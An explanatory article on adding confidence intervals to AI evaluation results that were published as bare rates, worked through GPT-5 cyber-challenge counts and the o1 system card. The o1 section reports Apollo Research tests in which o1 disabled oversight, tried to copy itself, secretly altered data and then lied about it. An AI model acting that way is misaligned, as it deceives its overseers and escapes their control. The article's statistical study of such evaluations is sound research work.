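# Adding confidence intervals to older AI evaluation reports that give only point estimates

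## What a point rate leaves out

AI evaluations test what AI models can do and how often they do something harmful. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and the results appear in research papers and in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Very often a result is a point rate, a single proportion with no statement of its uncertainty, such as a model solving 83% of the questions or misbehaving in 2% of cases. Normally, nobody reruns a report's tests after it is published. Retrofitting an older report means adding confidence intervals to its results from whatever data survive.

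A point rate like 83% leaves out how much the score might change if the test were repeated or its questions replaced. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a summary of a technical report from NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems: Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about simple tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether logical statements are valid. The models' results varied less between tries at the same question on the table task than on the fallacies task, but more from one question to another. Asking the same table questions again would therefore change the score relatively little, while replacing them with new ones could change it more. The reverse is true for the fallacies. The rate also leaves out the size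 of the test. With 100 independent questions, 83% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%, and with 5,000 questions the interval is about 82% to 84%.

An item is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation. A run is one attempt by a model at an item, or one pass over all the items. An evaluation sweep tests many models, tasks or settings in one batch. Evaluators usually work this way and report the results together, so a report can contain pages of point rates.

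A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Readers commonly take it to mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside the particular range reported, but that range either contains the value or doesn't, and the 95% describes the procedure. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, gives the common reading in his main text, corrects it in a footnote, and adds that the distinction hardly matters for practical decisions. He has a point for large tests, because Bayesian credible intervals, which can be read as probabilities in this way, typically have nearly the same endpoints. But the usual large-sample formula can fail on small tests. If a model succeeds in 0 of 16 attempts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which nobody should believe. Any procedure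 should therefore be judged by its coverage, the share of repetitions in which its interval contains the true value, which can be well below the nominal 95% on small samples.

### Where the variation comes from

The evaluators could have written or picked different questions, which would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of the same work, calls that population a "question universe".

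The model could also have answered the same items differently, because language models generally choose their words partly by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and the variation from the choice of items data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance, and the share of each depends on the test. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to one question is 1/6, so prediction noise accounts for two thirds of the total.

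The way evaluators run the test also matters. Wang lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the further sources of noise. For agents, the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and runs it through a task, can add noise too. Lastly, the scorer may be wrong or inconsistent, particularly if it is a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and check the grader for bias. This best-practice guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

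An ordinary interval, computed from the spread of scores across items, covers only the variation from the choice of items and from chance differences between answers. If every run used the same prompt, harness and judge, readers can't tell from the data how other choices would have changed the score. The interval also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may pose the same problem in several languages. After allowing for such clusters, Miller found that the standard error (the typical amount by which a score would vary between repetitions of the test) was about three times as large on the reading test DROP, nearly twice as large on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, and only a tenth larger on another reading test, RACE-H.

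A confidence interval does not correct for bias in the test. If the questions leaked into a model's training data, the score may be too high, and adding more leaked questions will narrow the interval without correcting the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

Which sources of uncertainty an interval should include depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the expected performance on exactly the items in the test, from generalized accuracy, the expected performance on the wider population of items like them. Benchmark accuracy treats the items as fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the model's answers. Intervals for generalized accuracy must also account for the choice of items, which makes them wider, so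 two models may differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in general. Wang thinks the fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. That seems right for most capability tests, since their readers want to know about an ability. But evaluators often do not specify which accuracy they mean, so whoever adds intervals later has to choose.

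### How common the omission is

The best count comes from Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. They used a keyword search, screening by a language model and review by 29 experts to narrow these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. About 71 of the 445 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

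Pairs of reviewers independently read 46 of the papers behind the 16% figure, and their agreement across all the questions was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it gives no rate for system cards. The 16% also counts uncertainty estimates of any sort. In a worked example, the same researchers credit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for standard deviations over several runs, which capture only the chance variation between runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rightly points out that the 16% does not mean every reported difference is noise. Many of the differences may well be real, but readers cannot tell which.

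Developers' charts have improved somewhat since then. Arawjo noticed more error bars in 2026 than before, but almost all of them showed one standard error on each side of the score. On a large sample, such a bar contains the true value in about 68% of repetitions. A 95% interval is about twice as wide, extending 1.96 standard errors each way. Suppose two models were evaluated on separate tests and their error bars are equally long and just touch. If the models were equally able, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six with one-standard-error bars, but less than one time in a hundred with 95% intervals.

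Labels are often missing too. According to Arawjo, Scale AI printed means with an unexplained plus-or-minus, and Anthropic described its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether they were standard errors or intervals. The only clearly labeled 95% intervals he came across were on a time-horizon chart from METR, a non-profit evaluator. This is one researcher's impression from a month of his social media feed, and nobody seems to have made a proper count. It is consistent with *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post that describes adoption as uneven. Readers of older charts can treat an unlabeled bar as a standard error unless the text shows otherwise.

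### The reasons offered

Conference checklists often ask authors directly whether they report error bars, so the reasons for leaving them out are on record.

Cost is the most respectable reason for leaving out intervals. The 2022 checklist guidelines for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave authors a model justification: "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive". Repeated runs do cost money. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents, ran 27 configurations once each on 220 tasks, for a total of 5,940 attempts. Five runs each would have taken 29,700. But a computer can calculate an ordinary interval in a moment from the scores evaluators already have, without any repeated runs. Cost can therefore excuse little more than a missing breakdown of the uncertainty into its parts.

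*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a clinical question-answering benchmark, ran every model once and called this "consistent with standard practice for multi-LLM benchmarks". That is probably true of the field, but readers still can't tell how far off the scores might be.

A large test set is a better argument for leaving out the interval. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) argues that 9,142 instances per model give stable estimates without resampling. If the instances are independent, the 95% interval around a proportion is at most about one percentage point each way, which is small for most purposes. But items in a large test set may not be independent. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and with the larger standard error that Miller found, its interval reaches 2.6 points each way instead of 0.9. Even where the items are independent, giving the interval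 in one sentence would take less space than explaining its absence.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) offers a related defense, describing its effects as "very large and far outside the error bars". Very large effects do hold up under any sensible interval, but readers can check the claim only if they have the error bars, or at least the number of items.

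The last reason is determinism. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. *EHRNote-ChatQA* argues that error bars "do not apply" to the 15 models it tested at temperature zero. Seven other models also had only one run each, at higher or default settings. In practice, identical inputs can still produce different answers at temperature zero. *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, attributes this to hardware, batching and the behavior of the developers' interfaces.

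A model's score is uncertain even if the model always gives the same answers, as an example from Wang shows. Two such models, A and B, answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, each score would vary with a standard deviation of about five questions, so B's lead of two is no evidence that it is better. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision. In his example, where difficulty is evenly spread, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if it previously had better than even odds on it, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This removes the variance of 1/6 between repeated answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is still 1/4. A single run is as uncertain as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the uncertainty.

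### What survives

How much of this can be corrected later depends on what the evaluators kept, which they decide early. *SQBench* reports that its evaluators did not archive fixed source revisions, server versions or the routing of individual requests, so nobody can reproduce every detail of their runs. Most older reports provide far less. The cases can be ordered roughly from the most evidence to the least.

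| What survives | What somebody can still work out | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: the model's stored outputs | Everything in the rows below, and a fresh scoring by people or by another judge model | The effect of prompts and harnesses that nobody tried |
| Item-level records: a score for each item and each run | Intervals that allow for related items; with several runs per item, separate intervals for benchmark and generalized accuracy | Mistakes by the scorer |
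| Counts, such as 3 of 16 | An interval that treats the attempts as independent | How far related items or repeated runs distort that interval |
| Percentages with a known number of items | Nearly the same interval, once somebody has recovered the count | As for counts, and sometimes the number of runs behind the rate |
| Percentages alone | No interval, only a range of possibilities for different test sizes | The size of the test |

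Some reports give only the spread over repeated runs. This spread measures random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

Reporting percentages instead of counts usually loses little information if the number of items is also given. A rate of 19% over 16 attempts can only mean 3 successes, and 83% of 1,000 items means between 825 and 834, which barely changes the interval. Leaving out the number of items loses far more. A bare 2% could mean 1 case in 50, which is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 10%, or 20 cases in 1,000, which narrows it to between about 1% and 3%. If the report gives no way to tell these apart, the most anyone can honestly add is a limits note, a written statement of what the method cannot show.

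## Counts reported without intervals: cyber tests in the GPT-5 system card

Confidence intervals are easy to add when a report gives counts, because an ordinary interval for a rate needs only the number of successes and the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a typical set of such counts. Before the release in August 2025, Pattern Labs, an outside security company, tested gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, on challenges that require retrieving a hidden piece of text from a computer system. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The card gives no intervals for these results, though it does give plus-or-minus figures for a set of virology tests.

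Pattern Labs concluded, partly from the model's four failures on the hard challenges, that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A confidence interval would show how much uncertainty so few attempts leave about the model's success rate on such challenges.

### The Wald interval

Write n for the number of challenges, x for the number solved, r = x/n for the observed rate and p for the true rate, the share the model would solve in the long run. If the challenges are independent and the model has the same chance p of solving each one, x has a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives r a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem, r is approximately normal when n is large, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p in about 95% of repetitions. The standard deviation depends on p, which nobody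 knows, and the usual remedy is to put r in its place. The result is the Wald interval, or normal-approximation interval:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 8 of 14, r is 0.571 and the standard error is 0.132, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%. For 17 of 18, it runs from 84% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 0 of 4, r(1 − r) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that four failures prove the model can never solve a hard challenge.

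If the model's true success rate on hard challenges were 10%, it would fail all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and each time the Wald interval would exclude the true rate.

The intervals OpenAI computed for its own tests in the card can fail in the same way. They come from a bootstrap, which draws random samples from the recorded attempts at each problem and measures how much the score varies between samples. If every recorded attempt failed, every sample contains only failures, so the interval has no width. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there were few attempts.

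### Three intervals that work on small counts

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the collapse by leaving p in the standard deviation. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p. With z = 1.96, that condition is

(r − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its solutions lie between

(r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

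When x is zero, the limits reduce to 0 and z²/(n + z²). For 0 of 4, the upper limit is 3.84/7.84, or 49%. The center of a Wilson interval is close to the rate you would get by adding two successes and two failures to the data, so it is nearer to 50% than the observed rate is.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) did without the normal approximation and worked directly from binomial probabilities. Their lower limit is the value of p at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and their upper limit is the value at which x or fewer would. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the limits solve

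lower: the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k = x, …, n equals 0.025

upper: the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k = 0, …, x equals 0.025

Software computes these limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is B(0.975; x + 1, n − x), where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. The lower limit is 0 when x = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when x = n. For 17 of 18, the lower limit is 73%, because a model with that true rate would solve 17 or more only one time in forty. The interval's coverage is never below 95% and is usually well above it, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

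The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which gives a little extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After x successes in n attempts, the distribution for p has parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval contains its middle 95%:

B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) to B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½)

By convention, the lower limit is 0 when x = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when x = n. This is technically a credible interval, but its coverage is similar to that of the Wilson interval.

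| Challenges solved | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 17 of 18 (94%) | 84% to 105% | 74% to 99% | 73% to 99.9% | 77% to 99% |
| Medium, 8 of 14 (57%) | 31% to 83% | 33% to 79% | 29% to 82% | 32% to 80% |
| Hard, 0 of 4 (0%) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 49% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 44% |

On the medium challenges, the choice of interval hardly matters, and the Wald interval is passable. On the hard ones, the three better intervals all include true rates above 40%. The drop from medium to hard could also be chance. If the 8 solved challenges fell at random among the 18 medium and hard ones, all four hard ones would remain unsolved about 7% of the time.

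The upper limits for 0 of 4 differ because the methods allow different risks of missing a high rate. A model with a true rate of 49% would fail all four challenges about 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% about 2.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval seems better for a dangerous ability, despite being wider, because setting the upper limit too low is the more serious mistake.

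### What zero successes can show

For a count of zero, readers often want only an upper bound. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four failures the bound is 53%. This is lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 60% because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side, while the two-sided interval has 2.5% on each. Anyone who adds such a bound to an older report should label it one-sided.

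There is also a shortcut for mental arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three". It is poor for four attempts, where it gives 75%, but it improves quickly:

| Failures without a success | Exact one-sided bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% |
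| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for it, *ChatGPT agent*, reports no successes in 16 runs without hints on a small simulated network called Privilege Escalation. For the GPT-5 card a few weeks later, OpenAI ran the scenario 30 times and ChatGPT agent solved it once. OpenAI attributes the higher score to the larger number of trials.

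If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in a row is (29/30)¹⁶, or about 58%. The earlier result of 0 in 16 was therefore weak evidence that the system could not solve the scenario. To exclude a rate of 1 in 30 with 95% confidence, OpenAI would have needed 89 failures in a row. The rate of 1 in 30 is itself an estimate, with a Wilson interval from 0.6% to 17%. The chance of 0 in 16 is 91% at the low end of that interval and 5% at the high end.

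OpenAI's main measure for these scenarios is pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, and its uncertainty is even larger. A random 12 of the 30 attempts will include the successful one 40% of the time, so that one success raises the estimate from 0% to 40%. For a single scenario, the formula 1 − (1 − p)¹² converts limits on p, the success rate per attempt, into limits on pass@12. The interval from 0.6% to 17% becomes one from 7% to 89%. The 16 earlier failures are also compatible with a pass@12 of up to 89%.

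One comparison in the GPT-5 card also involves small counts. OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model, did much better on these scenarios than gpt-5-thinking. Without hints, the smaller model solved Privilege Escalation in 2 of 30 attempts and gpt-5-thinking in none of 30. If the two models were equally able, two successes in 60 attempts would both come from the smaller model about a quarter of the time. The runs with hints, in which the smaller model solved the scenario consistently, are better evidence for OpenAI's claim.

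### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* ("CLT" is the central limit theorem), tested how well different intervals work on evaluations of this size. They simulated the evaluations because the true rate is known only in a simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then measured each method's coverage at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

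The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to the nominal level at all four test sizes, while Clopper-Pearson exceeded it.

Bowyer and colleagues show their results for the smaller tests only as curves, but the design is simple enough to calculate the average coverage exactly:

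| Nominal 95% interval | 3 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 50% | 77% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |

The 50% arises because the Wald interval has zero width, and so misses the true rate, when a test ends with all questions right or all wrong. If every true rate is equally likely, every score from 0 to 3 is also equally likely, so this happens in half of the tests.

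The design favors the Bayesian method, which assumes that every true rate is equally likely beforehand. The researchers generated the rates that way, so the method's average coverage had to match the nominal level. To check for this advantage, they also generated rates that clustered around particular values and, separately, fixed the rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. With clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as the tests grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the Wald interval.

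Average coverage can also hide poor coverage at particular true success rates. With four questions and a true rate of 4.5%, a 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 83% of the time, because a single success raises the lower limit to 4.6%. These misses overstate the model's ability, which matters less when the concern is a dangerous ability.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or their Bayesian interval, which uses the parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1 instead of the Jeffreys interval's x + ½ and n − x + ½. For 0 of 4, their Bayesian interval runs from 0.5% to 52%, while the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals start at zero. A lower limit above zero is awkward when readers want to know whether the model can solve such challenges at all.

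The same researchers also simulated tests with related questions. On small tests, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster of questions had the right coverage, while the plain Wald interval and the version with Miller's adjustment for clusters did not. Their simulations also favored Bayesian intervals for comparing two models and for the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that isn't a simple average. But readers can't apply the Bayesian model for related questions to the Pattern Labs counts, because it needs the number of successes in each cluster. The GPT-5 card breaks down results by difficulty and by type of attack separately, with no table that crosses the two.

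### When the normal approximation is good enough

On a large test, the Wald interval is fine. For 830 right answers out of 1,000, it runs from 80.7% to 85.3%, and the Wilson interval runs from 80.5% to 85.2%. The endpoints differ by about a tenth of a point, which is too little to change a decision. The normal approximation also extends easily to scores other than right or wrong, to differences between two models on the same questions and, as Miller showed, to clustered questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it suits tests with thousands of independent examples.

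They still prefer the alternatives in general, because these are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests. They decline to name a size above which the normal approximation is safe, since that depends on the test. Their slowest calculation took 0.2 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle. They also point out that evaluators often split large benchmarks into small parts. The Pattern Labs results are split this way, with 36 challenges in groups of 18, 14 and 4.

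For rates, the numbers of successes and failures are a better guide than the size of the test to whether a Wald interval will stay between 0% and 100%. On any test of 14 or more items, the lower limit is below 0% if there are one to three successes, and the upper limit is above 100% if there are one to three failures, as with 17 of 18. A safety test with a thousand prompts can therefore have the same problem as one with a handful of challenges. For 2 harmful answers in 1,000, the Wald interval runs from −0.1% to 0.5% and the Wilson interval from 0.05% to 0.7%.

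I see little reason to use the Wald interval on bare counts in older reports, since anyone with x and n can compute the Wilson interval just as quickly.

### Hand-picked challenges and repeated attempts

All these formulas treat the challenges as a random sample from some larger population, but the Pattern Labs challenges were not a random sample. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, writes in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that they came from its internal suite. Neither that page nor the card explains how the testers chose the challenges or sorted them into easy, medium and hard. An interval of 0% to 60% for "hard challenges" is therefore valid only if the four failed challenges were typical of some wider group. If the testers picked unusually difficult ones, the interval will be too low for hard challenges in general, and no formula can correct for that.

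The binomial intervals are, if anything, too wide for measuring accuracy on these 36 challenges alone, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. When the model's chance of success differs between challenges, the number solved varies less between repetitions than the binomial formula assumes. In the extreme case, the model always solves the same 8 medium challenges and never solves the other 6, so every repetition gives 8 of 14 and the score on this set has no uncertainty. The interval of 33% to 79% would still be reasonable for accuracy on similar medium challenges.

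The system card also doesn't define "solved" or give the number of attempts, though OpenAI says Pattern Labs ran the model on each challenge several times. The model's average success rate was 51% on challenges about evading detection, 49% on simulated network attacks and 35% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If these are averages over the same 36 challenges, the overall average must lie between 35% and 51%. Yet the model solved 25 of the 36, or 69%, so "solved" almost certainly includes challenges on which it sometimes failed, and probably means at least one success in several attempts.

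On that reading, the count depends on how many attempts the model got at each challenge. A challenge that the model solves in 10% of attempts has a 10% chance of counting as solved after one attempt, 41% after five and 65% after ten. The interval for 8 of 14 then applies to the share of medium challenges that the model would solve at least once in the same unknown number of attempts, not to its success rate per attempt. It isn't comparable with a count from another report that used a different number of attempts.

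Knowing the number of attempts per challenge would make the zero on the hard challenges more informative. If Pattern Labs made ten independent attempts at each, the one-sided bound with n = 40 would limit the model's average success rate per attempt on these four challenges to about 7%. The forty failures would provide much less information about other hard challenges, because the sample would still contain only four. The interval for the share of hard challenges that the model solves at least once in ten attempts would still be 0% to 60%.

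With the number of successes and attempts for each challenge, a statistician could estimate both the success rate per attempt and how much it varies between challenges. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian model for this, in which each challenge has its own success rate and all the rates come from a common distribution. They say they don't know how best to build an equivalent from the normal approximation. Pattern Labs must have had these counts to calculate its average success rates, but the card gives only the totals. Until somebody publishes the counts for each challenge, an accurate entry for the hard challenges would be "0 of 4 solved; 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 0% to 60%, if the challenges are a random sample; attempts per challenge not stated".

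## Percentages reported without counts: the o1 system card and a mathematics benchmark

Many reports print rates without the counts needed to calculate a confidence interval. One example is a table in the December 2024 system card for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (OpenAI, 2024). The table gives results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group that placed o1 in artificial situations where it had a reason to work against its developers or users. The model interfered with its own oversight at a rate of 0.05, tried to copy itself at a rate of 0.02 and secretly altered data at a rate of 0.19. The table also gives the rates at which the model then lied about what it had done. It doesn't give the number of runs behind any of these figures.

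The number of runs matters even for simple comparisons. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, altered data at a rate of 0.26. The drop from 0.26 to 0.19 could easily be chance if each model had 100 runs (p ≈ 0.23), but it would be almost four standard errors if each had 1,000.

### Looking for the number of runs

The first place to look for the counts is the card itself, including the table's caption and the surrounding text. OpenAI prints counts elsewhere in the card. For example, in a separate check, a monitoring model flagged 180 of 102,443 answers as deceptive. The section on Apollo's tests has no counts, but it refers readers to Apollo's full report for details of the method.

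That report is the next place to look, but only for its sample sizes. A sample size is usable if it comes from the same test and the same version of the model. The version may differ because outside testers often work with early versions, as METR did when it tested o1 for the same card.

The last resort is to write to Apollo. It must have had the counts to calculate the rates, so it can easily answer a request for two whole numbers per cell, the total runs and the runs that showed the behavior. For the follow-up rates, the request should also cover whether Apollo scored each run once or several times.

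### From a rounded rate back to counts

Suppose the number of runs n is known and the printed rate has two decimals. The true rate in the data then lies within 0.005 of the printed one, and only a few whole numbers of successes k fit:

1. List every whole k for which k/n is within 0.005 of the printed rate. Include exact ties, because programs differ in how they round them.
2. If no k fits, stop. Either n is wrong, the rate is not a simple proportion, or somebody made a mistake.
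3. Compute an interval for each k on the list.
4. Report the envelope, which runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit.

Both limits of the Wilson interval rise with k, so the envelope can be calculated from the smallest and largest k alone. For a reported rate of 0.19 and 200 runs, k can be 37, 38 or 39. The envelope runs from 13.7%, the lower limit for 37, to 25.5%, the upper limit for 39. If the true count is one of these values, the envelope contains the Wilson interval for that count, so its coverage is at least as high as that interval's.

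The second step has a precedent in psychology. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a published average is possible for the stated sample size, n. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.48. Researchers usually use GRIM to find errors in papers that state n, but the same arithmetic can rule out values of n when a paper doesn't state it. For example, a reported rate of 0.05 or 0.19 rules out 50 runs, because rates from 50 runs are always multiples of 0.02.

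Readers can even work out a missing denominator from several percentages that share it. In another part of the o1 card, people who were trying to provoke unsafe answers compared o1 with GPT-4o, an older model. They rated o1 safer in 59.75% of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and called 11.76% a tie. The smallest total that fits all three figures is 323 conversations, split 193, 92 and 38, and the next is 646. If the total was 323 and the conversations were independent, the Wilson interval for o1's share is 54% to 65%.

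The monitoring result shows how the method can fail. OpenAI reports 180 flagged answers out of 102,443 as 0.17%, but the correct rounding is 0.18%. The card also splits the flagged answers into three groups of 0.09%, 0.04% and 0.04%, so OpenAI probably got the total by adding these rounded figures. A reader who had only the number of answers and the 0.17% would list counts from 170 to 179 and miss the true count of 180. The effect is tiny here, because the envelope would be 0.14% to 0.20% instead of 0.15% to 0.20%. When a reported rate may be a sum or average of other rounded figures, it is safer to allow for an error of a full unit in the last digit.

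### When the number of runs stays unknown

Without n, the honest option is to print the envelope for several plausible values. For o1's three rates, with Wilson intervals, the result is:

| Number of runs | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 run: 0.4% to 10.5% | impossible | impossible |
| 100 | 2 runs: 0.6% to 7.0% | 5 runs: 2.2% to 11.2% | 19 runs: 12.5% to 27.8% |
| 200 | 3 to 5 runs: 0.5% to 5.7% | 9 to 11 runs: 2.4% to 9.6% | 37 to 39 runs: 13.7% to 25.5% |
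| 500 | 8 to 12 runs: 0.8% to 4.1% | 23 to 27 runs: 3.1% to 7.7% | 93 to 97 runs: 15.4% to 23.1% |
| 1,000 | 15 to 25 runs: 0.9% to 3.7% | 45 to 55 runs: 3.4% to 7.1% | 185 to 195 runs: 16.2% to 22.1% |

Rounding loses the most precision when a small rate comes from a large test. If exactly 20 of 1,000 runs showed the behavior, the interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%. Since the printed 0.02 could stand for 15 to 25 runs, the envelope is 0.9% to 3.7%. More runs would not help much, because even a million runs would leave an envelope of at least 1.5% to 2.5%. One more decimal place in the table would have prevented most of this loss.

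For the same reason, a printed 0.00 could mean anywhere from zero to five cases in 1,000 runs. GPT-4o has a rate of 0.00 for all three behaviors, and the table has a dash where its rate of lying afterwards would go. The dash suggests that the counts were exactly zero, so there were no cases to follow up.

The rows of such a table are alternatives, so a reader shouldn't average them or pick the most convenient one. The choice of plausible values also needs a reason, such as the number of runs in similar tests by the same evaluators.

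### Rates among the runs that misbehaved

The denominator of each follow-up rate in the o1 table is the number of runs in which the model misbehaved, which may be a small part of the total. The table gives a rate of 0.02 for o1 trying to copy itself and 1.00 for lying afterwards. If Apollo made 100 runs, o1 tried to copy itself in two and lied after both, and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for the lying rate is 16% to 100%. With 50 runs, the count would be 1 of 1 and the interval 2.5% to 100%. With 1,000 runs, at least 15 would have shown the behavior, and the lower limit would be at least 78%. A large evaluation can therefore leave a small sample for a follow-up rate without anyone noticing, and the Wald interval is then no more reliable than Bowyer and colleagues found it on short tests.

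Conditional rates can also help set a minimum for the missing denominators. When o1 interfered with its oversight, it lied about this at a rate of 0.98. A rate can't round to 0.98 with fewer than 40 cases, because a single exception among 39 lowers it to 0.974. So if Apollo scored each of these runs once, at least 40 runs showed the behavior. These were about 5% of all runs, and less than 5.5% given rounding, so there must have been at least 728 runs in total. Whatever the exact total, the 95% interval for the rate of 0.05 lies between 3.3% and 7.4%.

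The same reasoning applies to the altered data. A follow-up rate of 0.99 requires at least 67 cases, so there were at least 344 runs. The interval for the rate of 0.19 therefore lies within the range 14.8% to 24.0%.

These bounds depend on each run having one score. The card describes the follow-ups as interviews, and Apollo may have scored several answers in each. With three scored answers per interview, 14 runs would be enough for a rate of 0.98, and the total could be as low as 255. The bounds also can't be applied to the attempts at copying, since Apollo may have run each test a different number of times. If the copying test also had 728 runs, between 11 and 18 showed the behavior, and the lower limit for the 1.00 would be at least 72%.

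In a milder version of the tests, Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue that goal strongly. OpenAI gives the rate of interfering with oversight as "<1%" in the text and as 0.01 in the table. Both are right only if the rate was between 0.5% and 1%. The follow-up rate of 0.80 requires at least five cases of interference, so with one score per run there were more than 500 runs. But if there were only five cases, the 0.80 is 4 of 5, with an exact interval from 28% to 99.5%.

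### An outside re-analysis of a mathematics benchmark

When a report does state the size of its test, outsiders can check its conclusions from percentages alone. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 new versions of each question, making 50 new tests of 100 questions each, and ran 25 models on them. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers hypothesized that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. The paper first came out in October 2024, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes it as still commonly discussed.

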